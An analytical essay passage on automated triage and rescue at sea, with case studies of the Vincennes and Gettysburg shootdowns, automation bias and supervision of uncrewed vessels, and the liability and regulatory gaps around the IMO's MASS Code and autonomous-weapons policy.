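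The inquiry described the failures as systemic, and it would be wrong to blame them on one officer's prejudice. The watch at Dover should have had three operational staff but had one fully qualified member and two trainees. The coordinator worked a 12-hour shift without a break. The inquiry attributed the failures to pressure, poor supervision and the limits of remote support, as well as to the belief about exaggeration.

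Some calls probably were exaggerated, but that would not have justified setting the case aside. Suppose only one in five calls reporting a sinking boat was true. A call about 33 people would still mean an expected 6.6 people in the water, slightly more than the six at site A. A planner that multiplied the probability by the number of people would rank such a call near the top of the list. It would drop the call only if it had been programmed, or had learned, to treat an unlikely emergency as no emergency.

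The software could easily learn this from HM Coastguard's records. The inquiry found that staff at Dover routinely failed to record relevant information, or recorded it late, because they were overwhelmed. The busiest nights, when a real emergency was most likely to be missed, would therefore be the worst documented. If the logs show many alarming calls followed by a closed case, software trained on them might give alarming calls from small boats little weight. It would then express the officers' belief as a number, which would be harder to dispute than a colleague's opinion.

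On the other hand, a simple program could have helped that night by comparing the boats that *Valiant* had met with the description of the boat the call came from, and keeping the case open while they differed. The Search and Rescue Convention allows a centre to end an operation as successful only on the basis of reliable information, and such a mismatch is a sign that the information is not reliable.

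The government's interim response relies mostly on training and staff. In April 2024, all HM Coastguard operations staff received training on "normalcy bias", the tendency to assume that an unusual situation is an ordinary one. Each caller also now gets an identifier that stays open until staff match it to a rescued boat. The identifier is probably more dependable than the training, because it still works when the person using it is exhausted.

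### Machines that sort casualties

Researchers have gone further with machine triage on land than at sea, partly because armed forces expect wars with too few medics. Longo describes the Aerial Remote Triage System, a protocol for sorting casualties by drone based on whether they have major bleeding, can walk, are conscious and show signs of life. Casualties receive instructions by one-way audio. Those who seem dead go into a special "violet" category, because the protocol's designers think nobody can ethically declare a death from a distance.

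The violet category would be useful at sea, where a motionless person in a lifejacket may be dead or unconscious. The instructions would work less well because a swimmer may not hear them over the wind or may not understand the language, and the drone would record no response in either case. Language was already a problem in the Channel, where HM Coastguard had an interpreting service but generally did not use it for small boats.

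The sensors are not yet good enough for decisions of this kind. The drone experiment failed to measure heart rate in a third of recordings, and the measurements it did obtain were off by an average of 14.3 beats per minute, enough to make a racing pulse look nearly normal. Movement, lighting, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected the result. If the software works less well on darker skin, an average error does not show this, and casualties with darker skin will more often get the wrong priority. Longo therefore wants developers to report missed people, unusable readings and cases in which an error changed someone's priority, as well as overall accuracy. Most of the systems have also been tested only on healthy volunteers, simulated injuries or small samples.

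DARPA's In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, starts from the fact that experienced medics disagree about hard cases, so there is often no correct answer against which to score a machine. Its researchers instead try to measure the attributes that guide a trusted person's decisions, build software that decides in a similar way, and test whether people are more willing to delegate to software that matches their own attributes.

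In an early study of this kind, *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios around six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", the idea that people who are to blame for harm deserve less. They instructed several language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, to decide as someone high or low in a given attribute would. The instructions could shift the models' choices in the intended direction. The models are now old and the scenarios were short texts, so the result is little evidence of how well such software would choose among real casualties. But it suggests that a developer can set a machine's priorities almost as easily as the language it responds in.

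That is useful if the priorities are good. But a medic who believes in moral desert might treat the wounded attacker after his victims, even if his wounds are more urgent. Software that copied her would then break the rule in Article 12. Matching a trusted person's priorities is therefore not enough, and the legal limits have to come first. People waiting for treatment also have no say in whose values the software copies. An officer may trust it because it decides as he would, but that is no reason for an enemy sailor to trust it.

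How people and software divide the work also seems to matter. Longo cites experiments in which people who received a machine's advice, or delegated particular tasks to it, stayed more engaged and followed ethical rules more closely than when the machine carried out triage by itself. This favours software that marks possible casualties and shows how uncertain each detection is, while a medic or coxswain decides the order of rescue. However, a tired medic or coxswain may simply accept the machine's list.

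A drone that can tell who is wounded, exhausted or unable to move can find the easiest people to attack as well as those most in need of help. Longo supports an ethical checklist by Lee and colleagues (2026) that calls for "hard stops", fixed limits on what such a system may do, and sees them as a safeguard against a triage system quietly becoming a surveillance or targeting system. The danger is greater at sea, where one type of boat already does both rescue and military work. A navy that uses triage software on its boats should keep the results out of its targeting systems and be able to prove to the other side's medics that it does.

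## How well human supervision works

Coxswains who can change a drone's rescue list and officers who must approve an attack protect people only if they notice when the machine is wrong. The view that a person must decide and the view that operator and machine should be partners both assume that people will often notice, while Arkin's case for machines assumes that they often won't. The evidence on this comes from accidents, experiments and studies of remote operators, and most of it concerns attacks.

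### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system whose radar and computers track many aircraft at once. Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, so the crew had to judge that themselves, as well as decide whether to fire. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the last minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony, which contradict each other.

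The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Soon afterwards an operator received a single reply in a radio code that military aircraft use to identify themselves, and he reported the airliner as an F-14 fighter. The reply may have come from another aircraft at the airport, because the operator had first aimed his equipment there and it did not follow targets automatically. The ship's main system showed only a civilian code, but most of the team treated the airliner as an F-14 from then on.

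| Moment | What the system recorded | What a crew member remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles away | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet, the highest he saw |
| 15 nautical miles away | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| Around the time of firing | 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |

The man who kept the commanders informed about aircraft repeatedly reported that this one was descending and speeding up, and by the end he was shouting. His own screen would have shown a steady climb. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced that an attack is coming rejects data that do not fit. The senior air-defence officer told the investigators, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had passed the reports on to the captain without checking the screen in front of him.

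Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, but he was also dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide. One officer jumped up and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to show that he had heard.

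In the last two minutes, an operator pressed the button to request radar guidance for the missiles more than 20 times. The system rejected each request because an officer was pressing the wrong buttons and had not completed the authorisation. Such steps formally keep a weapon under human control. But the officer kept getting a message to select a weapon, and the procedure included no instruction to check the target again.

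Both the crew and the machine may have contributed to the error. In *The Fog of War*, the Navy historian Cox (2018) gives an explanation for the "descending" reports that the commanders who reviewed the case in 1988 did not have. Aegis first labelled the airliner as track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number used by the nearby frigate USS Sides. The number 4474 was reassigned to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

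The chronology from 1988 fits this account. It shows that an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. But the mix-up cannot easily explain all the reports, because the man who made most of them remembered noticing the change of number. The large shared screens also did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking into a way to add this.

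The captain of the Sides tracked the same aircraft on a less advanced radar and correctly judged it to be an airliner. According to Cox, he did not tell the Vincennes because he trusted that its more advanced systems gave it a better picture.

Arkin cites the Vincennes as an example of human error under stress. Software would certainly have read the altitude correctly, but it is less clear whether it would have held fire. Crist thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and did not answer warnings. The crew were also following guidance that labelled every aircraft from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", which Crist later ordered his staff to correct. A program with perfect data might also have fired if it had followed the same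 guidance.

### USS Gettysburg and the returning fighters

Thirty-six years later, the crew of another Aegis cruiser made a similar mistake with much worse data. On 22 December 2024, during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 fighters that were returning to their aircraft carrier. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile.

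The system that identifies friendly aircraft had been failing intermittently, as had Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on board believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets were labelled "unknown".

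The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch had just changed and that the new operators did not know the identification system was faulty. A missing friendly signal makes an aircraft suspicious when the system is working, but it means almost nothing when the system is broken.

The investigators found that, despite the faulty equipment, people across the carrier group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

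The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" (challenging a superior firmly enough to stop a mistake). It does not mention the equipment, but Navy officers told TWZ and other outlets that the identification fault affected ships "across the board" and that the Navy had since spent over $55 million on correcting Aegis software. Training and equipment probably both contributed. The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, so its crew had little chance to learn what returning jets normally looked like on their screens.

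People outside the ship also had the authority to stop the attack. Air Force Times reports that "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit, but that the carrier group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report. The cruiser had launched both missiles within about a minute. A supervisor's power to cancel an attack offers little protection if the weapon arrives before he understands the situation.

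Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes a more disturbing failure in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote before the Navy released its report and relied on unnamed sources, so his details should be treated with caution. By his account, the missile system automatically challenges a target before launch and will not fire if it receives a friendly reply, but faulty software sometimes delayed those replies. If he is right, the ship had a safeguard much like Arkin's governor, and it failed without any warning.

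Eyer also describes an operator who recognised the jet by its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking. The report got stuck in the computer. Supervisors therefore need a way to reach each other outside the system they are checking.

Neither accident can show how often supervision fails, because investigators seldom study mistaken attacks that someone stopped in time. The Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly fighter that night and did not fire at it, which may have been a successful check or luck. In both cases, the captain decided to fire, using a picture supplied by software. An officer who only watches a weapon that fires by itself would usually have less time than either captain had.

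### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments allow a comparison that accidents don't, because researchers know the right answer and can vary the machine's advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that the computer failed to report, and followed its wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted them.

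The Gettysburg's new watch showed automation bias when they took the missing friendly signal at face value. The Vincennes is harder to describe that way, because its crew believed each other over a computer that had the altitude right. Warning them to trust the computer less would have been bad advice. Operators need to know when to trust a particular reading, rather than trusting or distrusting the system in general.

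In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice. A representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

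This result is a warning against short training courses that make operators comfortable with a system without teaching them how it fails. It is weaker evidence about warships, because the participants were members of the public who were not under fire and whose mistakes could not kill anyone. Trained sailors might check more carefully, although the trained crews of the Vincennes and Gettysburg still misidentified aircraft. The experiment also tested only identification, and the triage experiments that Longo reviews suggest that how people and software divide the work matters too.

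### Watching a ship from shore

Remote operators know only what the vessel's sensors and software send them. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, argues that operators of uncrewed ships will depend more on technology because they lose the physical cues they would have on board. A captain on the bridge can feel the ship roll more heavily after taking on water, smell smoke, or hear someone shouting from the sea. An operator on shore learns of these things only if designers fitted the right sensors and put their readings on the screen.

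Distance can also help a supervisor. Cox describes how almost everything in the Vincennes's command centre went flying when the ship turned sharply to bring its other gun to bear. The crew also believed their lives were at risk. An officer on shore, facing neither problem, might have judged the airliner more calmly, but she would also have depended even more on the labels and track numbers that misled the crew.

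In a systematic review of research, Lynch identified seven factors that shape decisions in human-machine teams: decision support, trust, transparency, teamwork, the division of tasks, accountability and situational awareness. Lynch then used interviews, an analysis of a drone crash, and a step-by-step method for predicting errors in a remote control centre. The crash analysis compared the drone's landing attempt with how it was supposed to go, which is useful because operators are often blamed for departing from a procedure that did not fit the situation. These methods produce design principles before the ships or their operators exist. They can identify likely mistakes, but cannot measure how often a real operator would make them.

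*Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) adapts a scale for self-driving cars to the systems on a warship. From level 0 to level 2, an operator controls the task with increasing help from the machine. At level 3, the machine controls the task while the operator monitors it. A level 4 system can run alone, but only in certain conditions, and a level 5 system handles the whole task in all conditions.

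They advise navies to avoid levels 3 and 4 where possible. People are poor at watching a repetitive process for hours, so a bored operator at level 3 may not notice when she has to act. At level 4 she does not have to watch, but she must take over when conditions exceed what the machine can handle. In a car, this handover can be planned before leaving the motorway, and the car can pull over if the driver is not ready, but a warship may need the handover because a missile has just hit. The operator then has to understand a complicated situation that she did not see develop, and perform a task she may have had little chance to practise.

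The more reliable an autonomous system is, the less practice its operator gets at stepping in, but a system that can act alone only briefly saves little work. Adding a second automatic system to handle failures may not solve this problem. If the backup also fails, the operator steps in later, when there is more damage and less time to respond.

If Frizell and Weir are right, the MASS Code cannot make people ready to take over from the software at all times just by requiring it. They rely on general findings about human performance and on experience with cars, and report no tests of naval crews. Still, the watch on the Gettysburg were in much the position Frizell and Weir describe when they came on duty during a complex fight, unaware of equipment faults.

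If navies follow this advice, they must either keep the operator in control or trust the machine to run without anyone stepping in, even when it fails. The second choice may be reasonable for a boat that surveys empty water, where the navy would probably lose only the boat. But if a weapon that selects targets near civilian ships fails, it could kill the wrong people, which is a reason to keep an officer in control. That requires more officers, while navies want to run large fleets with small crews.

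Giving each operator several vessels makes handovers harder still. Suppose an operator oversees six boats, each of which needs her for ten minutes every two hours on average. She is then busy half the time, and when one boat requests help, there is about a 40% chance that she is already dealing with one of the other five. With two boats, the chance falls to about one in twelve. Real requests also tend to come together, because the same storm or attack affects every boat in the area, so a staffing plan that works on an average day can fail when supervision is most needed.

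### Lookouts and software in a search

The number of people rescued from the water can depend heavily on whether the operator searches or only checks what the software has found. Suppose a navy puts 100 dummies in the sea. A lookout working alone spots 50 of them and the software spots 70. If both search separately and their misses are unrelated, together they find 85. If the lookout only reviews the software's reports, she cannot find any of the 30 dummies it missed. If she also dismisses one in ten of its correct reports, the team finds 63, fewer than the software alone.

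She would still be useful for rejecting buoys and seabirds, which saves the rescue boat time. The gain from searching separately would usually be smaller than in this example, because the same wave or patch of glare can hide a swimmer from both her and the software. Field trials should therefore test lookouts, software and each way of combining them on the same dummies in the same sea. A single figure for "human and AI together" would not show whether the person added or removed detections.

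### When a supervisor can catch a mistake

Supervision is most likely to work when the operator has a source of information that does not share the machine's faults, and enough time to use it. The operator also has to know which parts of the system are working at that moment. On the Gettysburg, a spoken warning at the change of watch might have helped more than another approval step.

The rule for handling unidentified contacts also matters. If operators must treat them as hostile until someone proves otherwise, a confused operator will tend to approve an attack. Requiring operators to hold fire and look again protects the people in the aircraft or boat when an operator is confused, though it may endanger the ship.

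An operator's approval is only nominal if she would have approved anything the machine proposed, but a navy cannot tell this from her record of approvals. A crew that accepts 990 of 1,000 proposals may be checking excellent software or reading none of its output. The navy can find out which by planting errors in exercises. If the crew reject 45 of 50 false targets, they are supervising the machine, but if they reject only three, the navy should stop counting their supervision as a safeguard. The exercises should also include correct proposals, since a crew could otherwise score well by rejecting everything, and should take place at both the beginning and the end of a long watch.

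### The strikes of 2 September 2025

Commanders had video and time to make decisions when US forces attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean on 2 September 2025. The government alleged that the boat was smuggling drugs, and President Trump announced that 11 people had died. In November 2025 the Washington Post reported that two people had survived the first strike and were holding on to the wreckage when a second strike killed them. The strikes were about 40 minutes apart, according to press reports.

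The White House confirmed the second strike. It said that Admiral Frank Bradley had acted within his authority and the law when he ordered the strike, and that the aim was to destroy the boat and remove a threat to the United States. More broadly, the government held that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The Post had also reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave a spoken order to kill everyone on board. Hegseth denied this, and members of Congress who questioned Bradley said that he denied receiving such an order.

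Those who watched the video disagreed about what it showed. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, saw two men trying to right a boat loaded with drugs so that they could stay in the fight. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, saw two people in clear distress with a destroyed vessel and no means of moving.

Many lawyers reject the claim that there was an armed conflict. In their view, the law of war did not permit either strike, and killing suspected smugglers who posed no immediate threat was unlawful. If there was a conflict, it was still illegal to attack the shipwrecked survivors unless they resumed fighting. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. The government's best reply is that the men were still taking part in hostilities. Trying to right a wrecked boat is very weak evidence of that, even if there were drugs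 on board, because people in the water would do the same to avoid drowning.

This case seriously challenges the view that human control alone protects the shipwrecked. People chose the target, watched the result and ordered the second strike, so no software had to recognise the survivors. If the critics are right, a person in full control did what the law forbids. Even by the government's account, the men's lives depended on how a commander interpreted their movements, the same judgement that people fear a machine would get wrong.

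A governor with a firm rule against attacking people on wreckage might have blocked the second strike. But the government that gives the orders also writes the software's rules, and it could have programmed the machine to treat righting the boat as a hostile act, so the case does not show that machines would do better. It shows that a human decision protects survivors only if the person making it accepts that they are protected, and if others are willing to refuse an order that ignores that protection.

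## Who is responsible, and under what rules

In the Caribbean, someone ordered the second strike, so critics knew whose decision to question. When a vessel fails to rescue people, there may be no such decision. Suppose an uncrewed vessel passes four people holding on to an upturned boat at dusk. Its camera films them for 11 seconds, and its software estimates a 58% probability that they are people. The software sends an alert to shore only above 70%, so the vessel treats the wreck as an obstacle, steers around it and continues. Two people die that night. A fishing boat finds the other two in the morning, and they describe the vessel that passed them.

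Whether anyone has to answer for the deaths depends heavily on who owned the vessel. A cargo ship, a coastguard craft and a warship could all carry the same camera and software, but they come under different rules.

### A cargo ship under the MASS Code

The MASS Code applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, broadly those of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, and to the remote operations centres that run them. Paragraph 1.3.5 makes human oversight and control one of the Code's objectives. In IMO's wording, crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand a situation and take over. In this case the staff on shore had neither, because no alert reached them.

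The master stays responsible in every mode of operation and may work from the remote operations centre. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, and each new master needs time to understand the situation before taking over. Only one may be responsible at any moment, so investigators would know whom to question first. This rule does not prevent one master from being responsible for several ships at once.

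Under another paragraph, the master should be on board whenever there are "crew or persons on board". Read literally, this would require the master of a crewless ship to board it at sea as soon as it picked up survivors. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, since the search and rescue chapter provides for survivors to talk to the remote operations centre. But an owner's lawyer could cite the paragraph as a reason for not taking anyone aboard, so IMO should correct it in the binding version.

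The Code also requires a way to override the navigation software. The override should be simple, work independently of that software and let a person take control immediately. It would have saved the four people only if someone on shore had known there was a reason to use it.

#### What the software must do

Chapter 10 sets principles for the software. Staff should be able to understand how it reaches decisions, and an auditor should be able to trace it to the companies that develop, deploy or operate it. These companies should have ways to ensure accountability throughout the software's life. Designers should also prevent unintended bias, a principle the Code covers in a single sentence. If the camera missed the four because its makers had trained it on people in bright lifejackets, that would plausibly be unintended bias. But the Code gives no test for such bias, so an owner and a flag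 state could disagree about whether the ship had complied.

A more serious weakness is that most of the Code concerns the safety of the ship and anyone on it. The risk assessment in chapter 7 covers risks to people on board, the environment and the ship. The navigation system should monitor the ship's surroundings for safe navigation, which a vessel can achieve by avoiding a wreck without helping survivors. The software in the remote operations centre should help staff prioritise emergencies "occurring on board". The centre should also be able to communicate with third parties, including people in distress, but this helps only those who have a radio.

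The rules on records are stronger. The ship's systems should keep enough data to reconstruct automated decisions for at least 30 days after they are made, and investigators may request it. The log in this case should therefore include the 58% score and the 70% threshold. Thirty days may be too short if the survivors are in hospital in another country and nobody identifies the ship for six weeks.

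### Who would pay or face prosecution

The Code makes the master responsible, but this does not make her guilty of a crime. Regulation 33 of SOLAS requires a master to act on information that people are in distress. A prosecutor could argue that the ship had this information, since its camera had filmed them. But the duty is the master's, and a criminal court is unlikely to convict her of ignoring footage nobody showed her.

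Suppose a remote operator dismissed an alert as driftwood while the master was dealing with another ship. It is unclear whether the master must answer for the operator's mistake. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that the committee agreed the Code needed no separate provisions on delegating a master's duties "at this stage". National courts may have to decide the question after someone has died.

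The owner chose the camera and approved the threshold, so it is the obvious party to sue. But Article 10 of the International Convention on Salvage of 1989 protects owners from liability when a master breaches the duty to assist. This was reasonable when a master decided to sail past and the owner learned of it weeks later, but it is much less reasonable when the owner's choices kept the master from knowing that anyone needed help. The survivors could reply that they are suing over the owner's equipment, not the master's conduct. They would still have to persuade the court that the owner owed them a duty of care, and English law, for example, generally gives people no right to damages from a stranger who merely fails to rescue them.

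Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Code does not allocate liability. The firm expects claims to extend to remote operations centres and software developers, and suggests that shipping companies may divide the risk by contract. A contract between companies that settles which of them pays cannot give people in the water a right to compensation.

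A claim against the software's maker may be somewhat easier in Europe. A European Union directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect without proving that the maker was careless. The claimant must still prove that the defect caused the harm, and the maker would argue that the sea caused it. A court would also have to decide whether people in the water are entitled to expect a passing ship's camera to detect them.

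At the IMO's meeting in May 2026, one state wanted the Code's preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability for highly autonomous ships. Under strict liability, the owner pays for certain kinds of harm even if nobody was at fault. The adopted preamble does not mention liability. Strict liability works well for collisions, because it is clear which ship caused the damage. It could backfire for failures to rescue, because if owners had to pay whenever their ship's log showed a missed swimmer, the cheapest way to avoid paying would be to fit a worse camera. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply to any ship that passed within a set distance of the swimmer, whatever its equipment recorded. Owners would object that even an alert crew can miss a head among waves.

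The flag state certifies the ship, so it might also be at fault if it approved one that could not help people in distress. Another government would normally have to bring a complaint against it, and few governments start a dispute over a single missed rescue.

IMO knew about these problems long before it adopted the Code. gCaptain lists the master's legal role, the duties of remote operators and liability among the main issues that IMO's earlier review of its treaties left unresolved. Resolving them is partly the job of IMO's Legal Committee, which met in April 2026. According to the *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, the committee adopted a revised plan for its work on autonomous ships but thought it premature to set up a working group for its next session.

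### When the Code becomes binding

The Code has been in effect as a voluntary instrument since 1 July 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes plans to develop a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations considered this timetable unrealistic and proposed entry into force in 2036. IMO kept the 2030 adoption target but accepted that it might have to revisit it.

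Until then, governments are to try out the voluntary Code in an "experience-building phase" and report what they learn. The Maritime Safety Committee agreed to this phase in May, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how the phase would work. The committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so the arrangements are still undecided in early December. The working group's draft tasks for that session include a reporting template and the specifications of a shared database.

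The template will probably determine what evidence IMO has when it writes the binding rules. If governments report only collisions, groundings and lost connections, a voyage in which the ship avoided the wreck but abandoned four people will count as successful.

### A coastguard craft

Now suppose a coastguard owned the vessel and had sent it to look for these four people. A service that has taken on a search has a greater moral responsibility than a passing ship. But the MASS Code would no longer apply, since paragraph 2.1 excludes ships that a government owns or operates solely for non-commercial service. Regulation 33 doesn't bind such ships either, although SOLAS encourages them to act consistently with it.

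Bereaved families may find it hard to sue a rescue service. Four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, and the coastguard was accused of running the search badly. In *OLL v Secretary of State for Transport* (1997), an English court held that the coastguard owed no duty of care to the people it was trying to rescue unless it directly made their position worse. Misdirecting other rescuers was not enough. An officer who sends a trawler to the wrong place because a drone wrongly reported an area clear would therefore have a good defence under that ruling, even though the error may have led to deaths.

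Rescuers who fear being sued may hesitate, and money spent on damages cannot buy lifeboats. These are sensible reasons for the rule, but they apply more strongly to a coxswain making a decision in a storm than to an office that chose an alert threshold months earlier and had time to test it.

Human rights law provides another way to assign responsibility, at least to the state. In the Farmakonisi case, the European Court of Human Rights found in 2022 that Greece had violated the right to life, both in its handling of the rescue and in its investigation.

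A case against Italy is closer to the example. In October 2013 more than 200 people died when a migrant boat sank in the Mediterranean, although the Italian navy ship *Libra* was about an hour away. The UN Human Rights Committee found in 2021 that Italy had failed to protect their right to life. The boat was outside Italian waters and in Malta's search and rescue region, but the committee held that Italy had a "special relationship of dependency" with the people on board, partly because they had called Italy's rescue centre and the *Libra* was close by. In 2022 a Rome court ended the criminal trial of an Italian coastguard officer and a navy officer because the time limit for prosecution had passed.

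The four people on the upturned boat had not called the vessel that passed them. Their lawyers would have to argue that 11 seconds of video created a similar relationship, although no official saw it. That argument seems fair if the vessel was searching for them, since the state had already taken on the task, but it is harder to make if the vessel was a customs boat that happened to pass.

Responsibility may also be unclear if a company runs the vessel for the coastguard. The MASS Code excludes ships that a government owns or operates, so it might apply to a contractor's ship but not to the coastguard's own. Most such vessels are too small to come fully under the Code anyway, so the contract should name the person who can end a search and state who keeps the video.

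### A warship

In the last version, the vessel is armed and has sunk the boat, so its side must search for survivors under Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention. The state is responsible for what its navy does or fails to do, even if no individual was at fault or the software caused the error.

It is much harder to hold an individual responsible. The convention requires states to prosecute "grave breaches", such as wilful killing, but failing to search is not one of them. A prosecutor would have to show that someone knew the survivors were there and let them die. The doctrine of command responsibility is also hard to apply, because it holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes, and software cannot commit a crime. Military discipline is a more realistic option, since an officer who never asked whether the vessel could detect survivors, or who ignored a report that it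 could not, may have neglected his duty.

In the United States, makers of military equipment have unusually strong protection from liability because of *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off Virginia but could not get out and drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

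By the same reasoning, if the navy ordered a boat without rafts, the company that delivered it would probably be safe from a lawsuit. Responsibility would then return to the officials who wrote the specification. Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard hope that designers will think about survivors, but the law gives designers less reason to do so than the officials who place the orders. Even those officials risk little, since survivors from an enemy ship have almost no chance of suing a foreign navy.

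### National rules on autonomous weapons

Navies' rules for autonomous weapons concern the decision to attack. US Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An operator does not have to approve every target. Depending on the weapon and the situation, it may be enough for an officer to set the area, the time and the type of target. If the weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or obtain further input from an operator.

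Senior officials must approve most weapons that select their own targets, once before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. The 2023 revision added an exception for operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against objects such as missiles or other drones. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it covers a Corsair only if the vessel carries a weapon. The directive bears on rescue only through its general requirement that people who use such weapons follow the law of war.

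Britain's policy, which covers the Royal Navy, is similar in substance. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting limits on it beforehand. Both policies rely on the word "appropriate", which lets a navy treat a torpedo and a patrol boat differently, as it should, but also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a particular weapon involved too little human judgement.

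Many states must review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When a state studies, develops or acquires a new weapon or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. States conduct the reviews themselves and seldom publish them. A review works best for a weapon that behaves the same way after approval, but a software update may change what an autonomous boat classifies as a target. Reviewers should repeat the review after any update that affects targeting.

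### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts worked on a possible instrument. By 2025 its working text included a ban on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, limits on the rest, and a call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

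The treaty's review conference, from 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide what to do next. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as sponsors of a proposal to start negotiating a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Ukraine, which uses armed sea drones, was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

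UN talks on autonomous weapons ran past four in the morning on 21 November as delegates argued for hours over a few words. Diplomats told reporters that Russia's procedural objections had already led to the cancellation of some formal sessions (InfoCom, *ΟΗΕ*, 2026). All 128 parties had to agree, so the result was a compromise. It gave government experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

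Russia obstructed the talks most visibly, and LB.ua's headline blames it for blocking the agreement. But the United States also opposed binding rules, so there might have been no treaty even if the Russian delegation had been more cooperative.

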